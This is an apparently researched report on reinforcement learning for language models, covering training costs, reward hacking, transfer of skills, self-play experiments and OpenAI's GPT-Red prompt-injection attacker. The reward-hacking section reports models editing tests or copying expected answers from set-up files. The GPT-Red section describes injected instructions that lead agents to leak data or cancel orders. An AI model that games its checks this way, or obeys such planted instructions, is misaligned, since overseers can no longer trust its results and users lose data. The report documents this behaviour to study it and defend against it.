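Running the tasks may cost more than buying them. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes that a model makes 64 attempts at a task, each 500,000 tokens long, at $15 per million tokens. That comes to $480 each time a developer uses the task in training, or $2,400 over five uses. Mechanize sells expensive tasks, so it has an interest in this argument. It attributes the figure of 64 attempts to DeepSeek-R1, whose report gives 16. With 16 attempts the totals fall to $120 and $600, and a developer using its own chips may well pay less than $15 per million tokens. Even so, a badly made task wastes computing power every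 time a model attempts it, and it can also teach the model something the developer did not want.

### Reward hacking

A model can get a high score from a verifier without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. A model asked to repair a program might change the tests so that they always pass, or find the expected answer in a file and copy it.

The advantage formula makes this worse on hard tasks. If seven of eight attempts fail honestly and the eighth succeeds by cheating, that attempt receives the full +2.65 advantage. The formula uses only the score, so training makes cheating more likely, and the next group may contain two attempts that cheat.

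*K2-Horizon* includes an audit of how often its largest model passed tests this way. The K2 Team had the model attempt each of 89 command-line benchmark tasks eight times, and 500 of the 712 attempts passed. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then read the full record of each pass and flagged 24 as reward hacking, which lowered the pass rate from 70.2% to 66.9%. In eight cases the agent had read the expected answer in the task's set-up files. In five others it had copied the fix from the software project's public website. An engineer might reasonably do that, so whether those five count as reward hacking depends on what the task was meant to test.

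The 24 cases came from 10 of the 89 tasks, which suggests that a few badly sealed environments account for most cases. The audit covered evaluation, but a verifier in training would have rewarded the same attempts. Models also differ in how often they take shortcuts. *Signed RL Environments* (2026) cites a benchmark that deliberately offers them, on which the rate ranged from 0% to 13.9% across 13 models.

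OpenAI and Anthropic have been more open about this problem than about their tasks. *Signed RL Environments* cites Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), who found that a frontier model subverted software tests during reinforcement learning. It also cites MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), who found that models which learn to cheat in coding environments can then behave badly in unrelated ways. A flawed environment may therefore make a model behave badly elsewhere, as well as failing to teach it the intended skill.

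Developers have several defences against cheating. In tasks on speeding up code for AI chips, Moonshot penalises known tricks, and it gives no reward for web projects with faked results. Its system can also copy a finished sandbox and run the scoring on the copy, so that scoring can't disturb the original. *Signed RL Environments* proposes basing the reward on a protected record of everything the agent did. It also proposes testing each environment with scripted cheats that must all score zero, though such tests can catch only the tricks that someone has thought of.

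Even when the record of an agent's actions is accurate, the reward can be wrong if it depends on facts outside the sandbox. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that faithfully retrieves an outdated fact. The record shows the search, but a reward based on old data still trains the agent to give the wrong answer.

DeepSeek avoided AI judges for R1's reasoning tasks because it had seen models learn to exploit them during long training. In the final round, it used preference-based rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps because it had found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking. This vulnerability limits how far a developer can extend reinforcement learning to work that no program can check.

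### Does the practice carry over?

Most valuable work has no set of correct answers to check against. If training on mathematics and code also made a model better at legal advice or management, a developer would need only tasks that are easy to check. Otherwise, the developer would need a verifier for nearly every kind of work it wanted to improve.

There is good evidence that skill carries over from one checkable task to another. For *DeepSeek-V3.2*, DeepSeek took a model that had not yet had reinforcement learning and trained it only on synthetic agent tasks, and it improved substantially on three outside benchmarks of tool use. The synthetic tasks were hard enough to be useful, since an earlier DeepSeek model solved only 12% of a sample of 50 and the best closed model solved 62%. Xiaomi reports broader gains for MiMo-V2-Flash, where reinforcement learning on coding tasks also improved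 results in mathematics and general reasoning.

Both results come from the developers themselves, and benchmarks in mathematics, tool use and general reasoning mostly have answers that can be checked. The results may not extend to other kinds of tasks. DeepSeek found that R1-Zero, whose training focused on reasoning, had limited performance in writing and open-domain questions, and it added other training for R1.

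Models have also improved at office work. On GDPval, an OpenAI test of professional tasks from 44 occupations, experts rated GPT-5.2's work as good as or better than a human professional's about 71% of the time, according to Kourabi and Patel. But this can't be used as evidence that practice at mathematics and code transfers to office work, because developers were by then also buying training environments for spreadsheets, presentations and finance. OpenAI has not published a GDPval result for a model that practised only mathematics and code. The growth of the market for office environments is weak evidence that transfer is incomplete, since developers would have little reason to buy them if coding practice taught office work just as well.

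### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new. When each solution is scored 0 or 1, training can only reinforce solutions the model has already produced. It might therefore just make existing abilities more reliable.

One way to test this is to allow many attempts. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. If training raises its success rate to 60%, the improvement is large for a user who asks once, but the model could already solve the problem. Yue and colleagues compared trained models with the originals in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models solved more problems when given many. Training had apparently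 made the models favor approaches that usually worked and use rarer ones that occasionally worked less often. Distillation, by contrast, did enable models to solve new problems.

Another result in the survey by Yu and colleagues suggests the same. Training on a single well-chosen example worked about as well as training on 7,500. One example can't teach much mathematics, so the training must mainly have drawn out what the model had already learned.

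*ProRL* (NVIDIA, 2025) reached a different conclusion after training a small model for much longer on a wider range of tasks. The trained model solved some problems that the original had failed on every attempt. This is possible because practice on easier problems can raise the success rate on a harder one from practically zero to a level where reinforcement learning has successes to reward. The conclusions may therefore differ largely because the training differed in length and variety. Both experiments used models far smaller than today's best, and the developers with the longest training runs have not published this test.

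The distinction also matters less in practice than it first appears. If a model finds the right answer once in 1,000 attempts and nobody can tell which one it is, the ability is of no use to the user. When a program such as a proof checker can test each answer with little compute, that success rate may already be good enough.

### OpenAI's olympiad model

In 2025, an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It solved five of the six problems, and on the sixth it replied that it had no answer. Competitors must write full proofs, which a program can't score by checking a final number.

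The three researchers in the core team, Alexander Wei, Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown, described the work in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. They had the model write in ordinary language rather than Lean, in which a computer can check every step of a proof, because ordinary language can express far more of the world's problems. Wei said the early sign of success was progress on "hard-to-verify tasks", whereas earlier reinforcement learning had concentrated on rewards that a program could check. All three stressed that the techniques were general and that OpenAI planned to use them, or already had, in other systems.

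They did not explain what scored the proofs during training. It might have been another model, a rubric or something else. Three former medallists graded each final proof and agreed unanimously, but they were evaluating the finished model. Brown also declined to give much detail about how several agents had worked on a problem in parallel.

The result is good evidence that reinforcement learning can work without answer keys. It is weaker evidence about open-ended work, because a proof is hard to check but still either right or wrong, as the graders' unanimity shows. Three experienced managers might never agree on which of two business plans is better. Kourabi and Patel add that the model benefited from large amounts of mathematics and code data. If they are right, some of the improvement came from ordinary training on checkable tasks, though OpenAI has not said how much.

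### The gap with open-ended work

Open developers are now trying to turn open-ended tasks into ones that a model can score. In *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek replaced the separate reward models it had used earlier with the model itself, which grades attempts against rubrics. Reinforcement learning improves its answers and its grading together. DeepSeek describes the scoring as highly robust and says that it needed only a small set of human judgements. But a model that grades its own work may overlook the same errors it makes when answering, and a rubric rewards only what its author thought to include, so an essay can meet every criterion and still be dull or wrong-headed.

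Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. One reason to expect such a gap is that developers can automatically produce tens of thousands of coding tasks for training and score millions of attempts, while each good rubric for legal or medical work takes an expert's time. The gap could narrow if judges like DeepSeek's prove reliable, or if OpenAI's techniques work as well elsewhere as they did for proofs.

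The gap is hard to measure because open-ended work is hard to check, which also makes it hard to train models on. Code benchmarks can show a change of one percentage point, but judgements of open-ended work are slower, more expensive and noisier, so real progress there may take longer to show. A fair test would compare the same model before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks alone, with experts judging its open-ended work without knowing which version produced it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have the models needed for this comparison, but none has published one.

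## Self-play in published research

A model needs harder tasks as it improves, and self-play can keep supplying them because the opponent or task-setter improves too. Published experiments show that this works in small language models, but without the mathematical guarantee that self-play has in some games.

### Why self-play suits two-player games

Go, chess and two-player poker are zero-sum games, meaning whatever one player wins, the other loses. Each has a minimax strategy, which secures the best average result a player can guarantee against any opponent.

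In rock-paper-scissors, the minimax strategy is to pick each move with probability one third. Whatever the opponent does, a player using this strategy wins a third of the rounds on average and loses a third. If a win scores +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, the player's average score is zero. An opponent can exploit any other strategy. For example, if a player picks rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays paper wins 50% of rounds and loses 25%, for an average score of +0.25.

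Self-play finds and removes such weaknesses. When one copy plays too much rock, the other learns to play paper, so rock starts to lose. With the simplest training methods, the newest version may keep cycling from rock to paper to scissors, but the average of all the versions approaches playing each move one third of the time. Training against older versions also helps, and *A Survey on Self-Play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes this practice in its definition of self-play.

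The minimax strategy doesn't win as much as possible. In rock-paper-scissors, it only breaks even against someone who always plays rock, while paper would win every round. This matters less in Go and poker, because human opponents make mistakes that lose even to a player who isn't trying to exploit them.

### Why a helpful model needs something else

Suppose Ann and Ben must divide a book and a hat. Ann values the book at 8 points and the hat at 2, while Ben values the book at 1 and the hat at 9. If they can't agree, both get nothing. The obvious deal gives Ann the book, for 8 points, and Ben the hat, for 9.

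The game becomes zero-sum if each player's score is their own points minus the other's. The same deal then gives Ann −1, so she does better by refusing and scoring zero. To be unexploitable, a player must reject every deal that helps the other side more, including deals that help both.

If each player keeps their own points, the minimax strategy is useless for another reason. Ben can always refuse a deal, so Ann can guarantee herself only zero points, whether she negotiates well or never agrees to anything. An AI assistant is usually in this kind of situation, where it and its user can both gain and it has to work out what that user wants.

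Two copies of a model can also develop habits that work only when they play each other. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) cites earlier experiments in which agents trained by self-play invented ways of communicating that people couldn't understand.

### Noam Brown's argument

Brown, who built AI systems for poker and the negotiation game Diplomacy before he joined OpenAI, made this argument in a Latent Space podcast interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. He said many people see self-play as the next and perhaps last step to superintelligence. Language models already learn from human text and reason at length before they answer, much as AlphaGo learned from human games and searched ahead, so self-play may seem likely to make them superhuman too.

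Brown objects that self-play leads to a minimax strategy, which is the right goal only in two-player zero-sum games. In Diplomacy, which has seven players, he first tried the approach that had worked in poker, and it failed. A good Diplomacy player has to adapt to how the others play. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, a DeepMind paper by Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, likewise describes real settings as mixtures of common and competing interests.

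Mathematics has no opponent, so a developer has to invent one for self-play. If one model sets questions for another and earns a reward whenever the other fails, the setter could ask for the product of two 30-digit numbers, which is hard for a language model and teaches it little. Brown, quoted by the investment firm Amplify Partners, says that a setter with a zero-sum reward "will pose impossible problems", and that a setter rewarded when the solver succeeds half the time can flip a coin and ask which side came up.

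Liao and colleagues had two copies of GPT-3.5 bargain over books, hats and balls under three scoring rules. After each round of 500 games, they fine-tuned the model on the dialogues that scored above average. When each copy kept its own points, the average score rose from 0.4 to 5.8 out of a possible 7.5 in self-play, and from 0.8 to 4.9 with human partners. When the copies shared their points, it rose from 0.7 to 12.1 out of 15 in self-play, and from 4.6 to 11.6 with human partners. Under the third rule, which made the game zero-sum, the model did not improve against GPT-4.

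Self-play therefore failed in the zero-sum version of the game, the only one where theory gives reason to expect it to work, and succeeded in the other two. This is weaker evidence against Brown's claim than it seems. The untrained model reached a valid agreement in only 6.8% of games, and most of what it learned was to follow the rules and finish a deal. Liao and colleagues found no sign that it had learned negotiating tactics. Fine-tuning on example games alone, 300 of them in one test, produced nearly the same scores. The self-play training method was also much simpler than those proven to converge. The experiment shows that self-play can teach useful basics outside zero-sum games, but Brown's claim is that it won't lead to mastery there as it did in Go.

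### Copies that play games against each other

One way to keep the advantages of zero-sum games is to train a language model on them and hope that the skills carry over. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) did this with noughts and crosses, Kuhn Poker and a simple trading game. One model played both sides, writing out its reasoning before each move, and learned only from which side won. Training took 400 steps on eight computer chips.

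The side that moves first in noughts and crosses has an advantage, so a win means less for that side. Liu and colleagues therefore kept a separate average score for each role in each game and subtracted that average from each result. If the first player wins 70% of games and loses the rest, its average is 0.4, so a win counts as 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second. Without this correction, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its score on reasoning benchmarks fell from 44% to 40%.

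With the correction, the average score on eight benchmarks rose for all five models. Six of the benchmarks were in mathematics, and the models had seen no mathematics problems during this training. As a control, Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on 25,000 games played by a larger model, Qwen3-32B.

| Starting model | Before | After imitating 25,000 games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
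| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Another control replaced the second copy with a fixed opponent. Training collapsed when that opponent played random moves. When it was a Google model, the trained model's win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its gains on reasoning benchmarks levelled off early, apparently because it had found tricks that beat that one opponent. It therefore does seem to matter that the opponent keeps changing.

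It is less clear what the models learned. Training on Kuhn Poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score to 43.4, almost as high as training on all three games, and such a small game can't involve much mathematics. Liu and colleagues argue that the model learned general habits, such as working through cases one by one. GPT-4.1 found that habit in 72% of late game records and 71% of mathematics solutions.

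Alternatively, the games may have mostly taught base models to reason at length and give a usable answer, which ordinary post-training also teaches. The results fit this explanation well. Base models gained 8 to 10.5 points, while the two already post-trained models gained 2.0 and 1.4. In a separate test on six games, the self-play model won 59.5% of games against a stronger Google model, but an ordinary instruction-tuned model won 57.6% without any self-play. The main results also lack the most useful comparison, with a model trained on ordinary mathematics problems using the same amount of computing power.

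### One role sets tasks and another solves them

The other main design uses a setter, a solver and a verifier instead of a game. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used a single model as both setter and solver, with problems based on short Python programs. For example, a program might double a number and add 1, so an input of 5 gives 11. The setter can hide the output, the input or the program, and the solver has to work out the missing part. The verifier runs the code to check the answer.

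The setter earns nothing if the solver always succeeds or never succeeds. Otherwise its reward is

reward = 1 − solver's success rate

If one of eight attempts is right, the setter's reward is 1 − 0.125 = 0.875. If four are right, the reward is 0.5, and if seven are right, it is 0.125.

With eight attempts per task, the setter earns the highest average reward from tasks that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time. If the solver's true success rate is p, the average reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸, where the second term removes the cases in which all eight attempts fail. The average peaks at 0.65 when p is about 26% and falls to 0.50 when p is 50%. It is only 0.07 when p is 1%, because the solver usually fails all eight attempts at such hard tasks, which leaves the setter with no reward.

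The best 7-billion-parameter self-play model, which started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder, improved from 40.2 to 50.4 on an average of coding and mathematics benchmarks. The strongest competing model, trained on 57,000 human-curated problems, scored 48.6. Alibaba's own instruction-tuned model of the same size scored 46.7, so self-play beat ordinary post-training by about 4 points. On mathematics alone, the self-play model scored 39.1, while a model trained on 484,000 mathematics and coding problems scored 45.8.

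Zhao and colleagues also stress how well the skill carried over to mathematics. Self-play on code alone raised their model's mathematics score by 15.2 points, while six models trained on human-curated coding problems gained an average of 0.65. However, four of those six started from an instruction-tuned model that was already good at mathematics. The two that started from the same coding model as theirs gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, so the self-play result is still clearly better, but by less than the average suggests.

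*Absolute Zero* only partly answers Brown's objection. The system runs each program twice and rejects it if the outputs differ, which excludes many tasks that depend on chance. But a program that multiplies two long numbers passes this check because its output is always the same. If the solver gets it right once in eight attempts, the setter receives a reward of 0.875 for the kind of task that Brown called uninteresting. The reward doesn't distinguish useful tasks from tedious ones, but the benchmark gains show that enough of the tasks were useful.

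### Meta's experiments

Researchers on two Meta projects take opposite views of how much a model can learn without outside material. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025), Kuba, Gu and colleagues use one model as both a Challenger, which writes requests, and a Solver, which answers them. The Solver learns to maximise its reward and the Challenger learns to minimise it, the zero-sum arrangement that Brown warned about. The reward can come from a verifier or from a model of people's preferences, so the method isn't limited to tasks with a right answer. The team reports that self-play alone improved Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, on instruction-following, mathematics and coding benchmarks.

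The other project is much larger and uses real software. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue that self-play can't teach a model facts that are in neither the model nor the rules of its environment. They compare such a model to a person alone with a Python interpreter, who could learn every detail of Python but not what people have built with it. They therefore gave a 32-billion-parameter model real software projects, without telling it how to run the tests.

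In its first role, the model explores a project, works out how to test it, and introduces a fault. It also weakens the existing tests so that they no longer detect the fault. Software then checks that the fault is real, partly by repairing one changed file at a time to confirm that each contributes to it. In its second role, the model sees the removed tests and has to make them pass. When a repair fails, the broken program can become a new task.

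The model improved by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and by 7.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of 731. Both benchmarks describe problems in ordinary language, and the model hadn't seen such descriptions in this training.

The baseline is an unusually good comparison because it is a second copy of the model, trained with the same settings on the same software projects but with problem descriptions and tests written by people. The self-play model stayed ahead of it throughout training. Training the model only to repair faults saved from earlier self-play also worked less well than full self-play, so making new faults during training seems to have helped.

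However, when Wei and colleagues removed the solver's success rate from the setter's reward, so that the setter earned credit for any valid fault, the results were almost as good. They suspect that the setter learns too little about what makes a fault difficult from a single noisy number. If so, the source of the tasks may matter more than the precise reward for difficulty. Another Meta method, SPICE, also uses outside material. According to *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), its setter writes questions from documents, which supply the answers.

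### Results from 2026

*Skill Self-Play* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), written mainly by researchers at Alibaba, gives the setter a library of "skills". Each skill is a package of rules, examples and small checking programs for one type of task. After every round, the system repairs skills that produced faulty tasks, retires those whose tasks have become too easy, and writes new ones based on promising tasks that the setter invented without help.

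The study tested five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives average scores on choosing and calling software tools correctly. "Unguided" self-play has no skill library and simply discards tasks that fail a check.

| Starting model | Before | Unguided self-play | With skill library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.1-3B | 57.2 | 58.2 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 60.2 | 64.1 | 66.7 |
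| Qwen3-8B | 69.4 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 20.7 | 20.8 | 63.6 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 22.2 | 59.0 | 64.5 |

Ministral-3-8B gained 42.9 points, but this is little evidence of new abilities, because both Ministral models started with severe trouble following the required format. The three models that could already do the task gained 2.8 to 6.5 points, of which the library accounts for 1.2 to 4.3. On logic puzzles, where unguided self-play couldn't produce any valid tasks, gains ranged from 1.0 to 12.0 points.

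In another test, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct without updating either the setter or the copy of the solver that measured difficulty. The final score fell from 66.7 to 63.5, still 3.3 points above the starting model. About half the gain therefore came from practising on tasks from a setter that never improved, which is closer to ordinary synthetic data than to self-play.

*J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the setter and solver. A judge could extend self-play to tasks that no program can check, though a model judging its own work may overlook its mistakes.

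### How self-play fails

Self-play often keeps producing the same few tasks. When Wei and colleagues simply asked their model to introduce a fault, it tended to make one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. They got better training material by telling it to remove large pieces of code or undo past changes to the project. Huang and colleagues found that unguided tasks clustered around a few subjects and became easier, with the solver succeeding about 70% of the time. A skill library can also narrow the tasks. On one benchmark, using only skill-based tasks gave worse results than mixing in freely invented ones.

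Tasks can also drift towards whatever the setter is rewarded for, and researchers disagree about what to reward. The table shows the setter's reward for a valid task under three published formulas.

| Correct attempts out of eight | Zhao and colleagues | Wei and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.775 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.125 | −0.575 | 0.25 |
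| 8 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 |

All three formulas reward the setter when the solver succeeds at a particular rate, but a bad task can also produce that rate. Huang and colleagues report that a setter rewarded only for medium difficulty frequently writes ill-posed or unsolvable tasks. For example, a question might have two correct answers when the answer key lists only one. If the solver gives each answer half the time, the task looks ideally difficult, but the solver learns nothing from it, as with Brown's coin flip.

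Errors in the verifier are more dangerous, because training reinforces them. Where no program can check an answer, some methods treat the solver's most common answer as correct. Suppose a model makes the same mistake on a type of question 60% of the time and is right the rest of the time. The mistake will win a majority vote among 11 attempts about 75% of the time, and training will then make it more common. To reduce this risk in tool use, Huang and colleagues keep a task only if the solver's most common answer matches the setter's. This removes many faulty tasks, but also correct ones that the solver usually gets wrong, which may be the tasks the solver most needs.

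Gains from self-play also level off. Unguided self-play in *Skill Self-Play* stopped improving early in a run of only five rounds. The smallest model in *Absolute Zero*, with 3 billion parameters, appeared to stop improving after about 200 steps on tasks like those it practised. In the bargaining experiment, scores in the cooperative game with human partners peaked and began to fall before the tenth round.

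Finally, the starting model has to be good enough to produce some successes. Liao and colleagues also tried two open-weight models, Mixtral 8x7B and LLaMA-2-70B, but these reached too few agreements to learn from. Ministral-3-8B couldn't write enough valid tasks without the skill library, and after training with the library it still scored 0% on the largest logic puzzles.

### What small models can show about large ones

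The largest model of known size that improved in these experiments has 32 billion parameters, less than a tenth as many as the largest *K2-Horizon* model. The experiments still show that a model can improve by practising on tasks that no person wrote, provided something reliable checks the answers. Wei and colleagues also show that such tasks can be better than human-written ones, at least for one model and one kind of work.

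These papers don't show how much self-play would add to a leading model. Most of the models began with little or no reinforcement learning, so they had a lot of room to improve. Wei and colleagues chose a version of their model from before reinforcement learning. A leading developer would want to know whether self-play still helps after extensive training on other tasks, and whether it helps more than spending the same money on new environments. The already trained models in *SPIRAL* made only small gains, which is a reason to doubt that self-play would add much.

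In *Absolute Zero*, by contrast, gains rose with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. But three models, all from one family, are far too few to establish a scaling law, and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters gained only 3.2 points.

Some failures of small models may also disappear at larger sizes. A model that can't write a valid logic puzzle is poor at setting problems for self-play, but today's best models write valid puzzles easily. Larger models may also be better at finding loopholes in a reward, so that problem could get worse.

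Brown told Latent Space that OpenAI tries to reproduce interesting academic results, and that many don't work at scale or don't replicate at all. He didn't say whether OpenAI had tested any of these self-play methods. Only the developers can provide evidence from larger systems, as OpenAI did for GPT-Red and Google DeepMind did for AlphaProof.

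## Self-play that leading developers have confirmed using

OpenAI has used self-play on a much larger scale than in the published experiments, but to make its models harder to trick rather than more capable in general. It trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, against a population of defending models, then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. Google DeepMind has described another large system, AlphaProof, which learned to prove theorems with methods descended from AlphaGo Zero. Whether AlphaProof's training counts as self-play depends on where its practice problems came from.

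### How GPT-Red learned

In an indirect prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in emails or web pages so that an AI agent reading them will obey. In a direct prompt injection, the user tries to override rules set by the company that built the product. Developers hire people to look for weaknesses to these attacks (red-teaming), but people can't write attacks in the numbers and variety that training needs. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained a model to write them.

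Each round starts from an ordinary training task, such as researching a question online or fixing a program. GPT-Red receives a goal, such as getting the defender, the agent doing the task, to leak private data. It may change only material that a real outsider could control. GPT-Red tests drafts on the defender, examines the responses and submits a final version. The defender then continues its task with that version in place. Programs and AI judges check the result, and reinforcement learning updates both models.

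The attacker earns a reward if its attack keeps to the rules and achieves the goal. The defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and completing its original task. OpenAI has not published the values, but with one point for each success, the rewards would look like this.

| Outcome | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| The attack works | 1 | 0 |
| The attack fails and the defender finishes its task | 0 | 1 |
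| The attack fails but the defender doesn't finish its task | 0 | 0 |

Without the requirement to finish the task, a defender could get a perfect score by refusing to read any email. The last row makes the game not strictly zero-sum, but it is still a contest that one side usually wins, so Brown's objection to self-play in cooperative settings barely applies.

GPT-Red needed a variety of opponents because, in early runs with a single defender, it often settled on a narrow class of attacks. With many defenders, it learned to look for each one's weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues trained one attacker against nine fixed defenders and found that attacks that beat one did not always beat the others.

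In a smaller experiment, they also tested whether it helps to keep training the attacker. They trained defenders against a fixed attacker, a fixed attacker that could test its drafts, and an attacker that learned through self-play. The defenders facing the self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust. Later versions of that attacker were also better than earlier ones against nearly every version of the defender, so the two sides weren't just cycling through the same strategies.

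As in other reinforcement learning, the attacker found flaws in the scoring. Some of its direct attacks won because the defender's rules were ambiguous and the checking program counted a reasonable answer as a failure.

GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, and its opponents included OpenAI's earlier models up to GPT-5.5. Wallace and colleagues say the defenders trained at the same time as the attacker, but they also call the opponents in the final run "a suite of past defender models". It is therefore unclear how many of those defenders were still learning.

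### What it did for GPT-5.6

Self-play trained GPT-Red and its training partners, but probably not GPT-5.6. OpenAI's announcement of the project, *GPT-Red* (2026), says that the company finished training GPT-Red and then used it to write prompt injections, which were mixed with many other tasks in GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning. OpenAI had done the same with weaker attackers since GPT-5.3, according to the announcement, or since GPT-5.2, according to Wallace and colleagues.

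In the most quoted result, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. The test was OpenAI's recreation of a public contest in indirect prompt injection, with scenarios that were not in GPT-Red's training. The target was GPT-5.1, an older model that had not been trained against strong automated attackers.

Self-play explains only part of the 71-point gap. GPT-5.5, with no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the human testers when it wrote a single attack without trying it out. It did much better when it could test drafts on the defender, as GPT-Red could. GPT-Red still beat GPT-5.5 when both could test drafts, and that smaller margin better measures what the training added. Wallace and colleagues also warn that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

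GPT-Red also did well outside the contest. It attacked a live agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office and achieved all three of its goals, including cancelling another customer's order. On ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent, it matched GPT-5.5 on the easy ones and kept making progress on the hard ones, where GPT-5.5 stalled.

The results for GPT-5.6 as a defender depend heavily on how much of the test was new to it.

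| Test of GPT-5.6 | What was new | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injections by GPT-Red | The environments | 0.05% |
| GPT-Red in the copy of the public contest | The scenarios | Under 4% |
| Attacks that people had written for the contest | The scenarios and the attackers | None, after OpenAI corrected one grading error |
| Indirect attacks held back from training | Stronger attacks, new datasets, or a new field (coding) | From 11% to almost 50%, depending on the test |

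OpenAI's figure of 0.05% for GPT-5.6 Sol is an average over attempts, or one success in 2,000. If each attempt had that chance independently, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. The figure also comes from tests against the same attacker whose attacks the model had trained on. The perfect score against human attacks is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody had adapted those attacks to GPT-5.6.

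The last row of the table shows more about unfamiliar threats, although OpenAI deliberately made those tests hard. For one test, OpenAI ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. Grading errors also keep some of these scores below 100%.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6's normal capabilities "remain unaffected", which suggests that the model did not become safer just by refusing more requests or doing less. But it also means that GPT-Red provides no evidence that self-play improves general ability. It does show that OpenAI can run self-play stably on a leading model, which the experiments with small models could not establish.

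OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) states that the model "continues to scale our GPT-Red approach". The share of indirect attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so about one-eighteenth as many succeeded. For direct attacks, the share reached 99.99%, leaving almost no room to measure further progress on that test.

The system card also reports tests against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get help that a model should refuse. Half the prompts in the fixed tests came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to make training data, and the multi-turn tests used attackers quite different from those in training. OpenAI reports high refusal rates on the fixed tests and an improvement over earlier models on the multi-turn tests. These results are better evidence of general robustness than another score against GPT-Red would be.

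### What OpenAI keeps back

OpenAI's announcement compares the computing power used for GPT-Red with "some of our largest post-training runs". Wallace and colleagues describe it as roughly similar to the amount used for reinforcement learning on recent GPT-5 models. Neither source gives an absolute figure, and OpenAI hasn't published one for those GPT-5 models, so the comparison can't be converted into chip-hours or dollars.

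They do outline the algorithm in seven steps, but they leave out the formula for updating the models, the weights of the different rewards and the number of environments. OpenAI also keeps GPT-Red internal so that real attackers can't use its skills. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) reports that the company will not release it and that the model is weak at attacks spread over several messages.

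On the four levels of disclosure, OpenAI has covered GPT-Red's use and method well, and the amount partly. GPT-Red's effect on GPT-5.6 is less certain, because OpenAI compares GPT-5.6 with older models that differ in many other ways and has not published results for a GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks.

### Similar methods with published details

Researchers elsewhere have published the details that OpenAI left out, but for much smaller models and mostly for jailbreaks. In Self-RedTeam, the method from *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), one model plays both attacker and defender. Another model judges whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the defender refused. The attacker loses whatever the defender gains from these judgements, so the game is close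 to zero-sum.

They prove that the defender would answer every prompt safely if training reached an equilibrium, where neither role could do better by changing its behaviour. The defender can always score zero by refusing, so at equilibrium it scores at least zero even on the attacker's most damaging prompts, and therefore on every other prompt too. "Safely" here means that the judge model rates the answer as safe. Real training only approaches an equilibrium.

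Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, reject both parts of this design. They argue that a model that can write harmful attacks is unsafe as a defender, so their method, AdvGame, trains two separate models. They also object that an attacker with a zero-sum reward could win by making the defender produce gibberish, so they instead reward the attacker when the defender helps with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. The work, done at Meta, used 16 chips for at most 48 hours, and the code is public.

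A Microsoft team used GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, to train an attacker and a defender, updating them in turn (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Learning to Attack and Defend*). The table shows how often attacks from three collections succeeded against the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before and after training.

| Training | Scores from | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
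|---|---|---|---|---|
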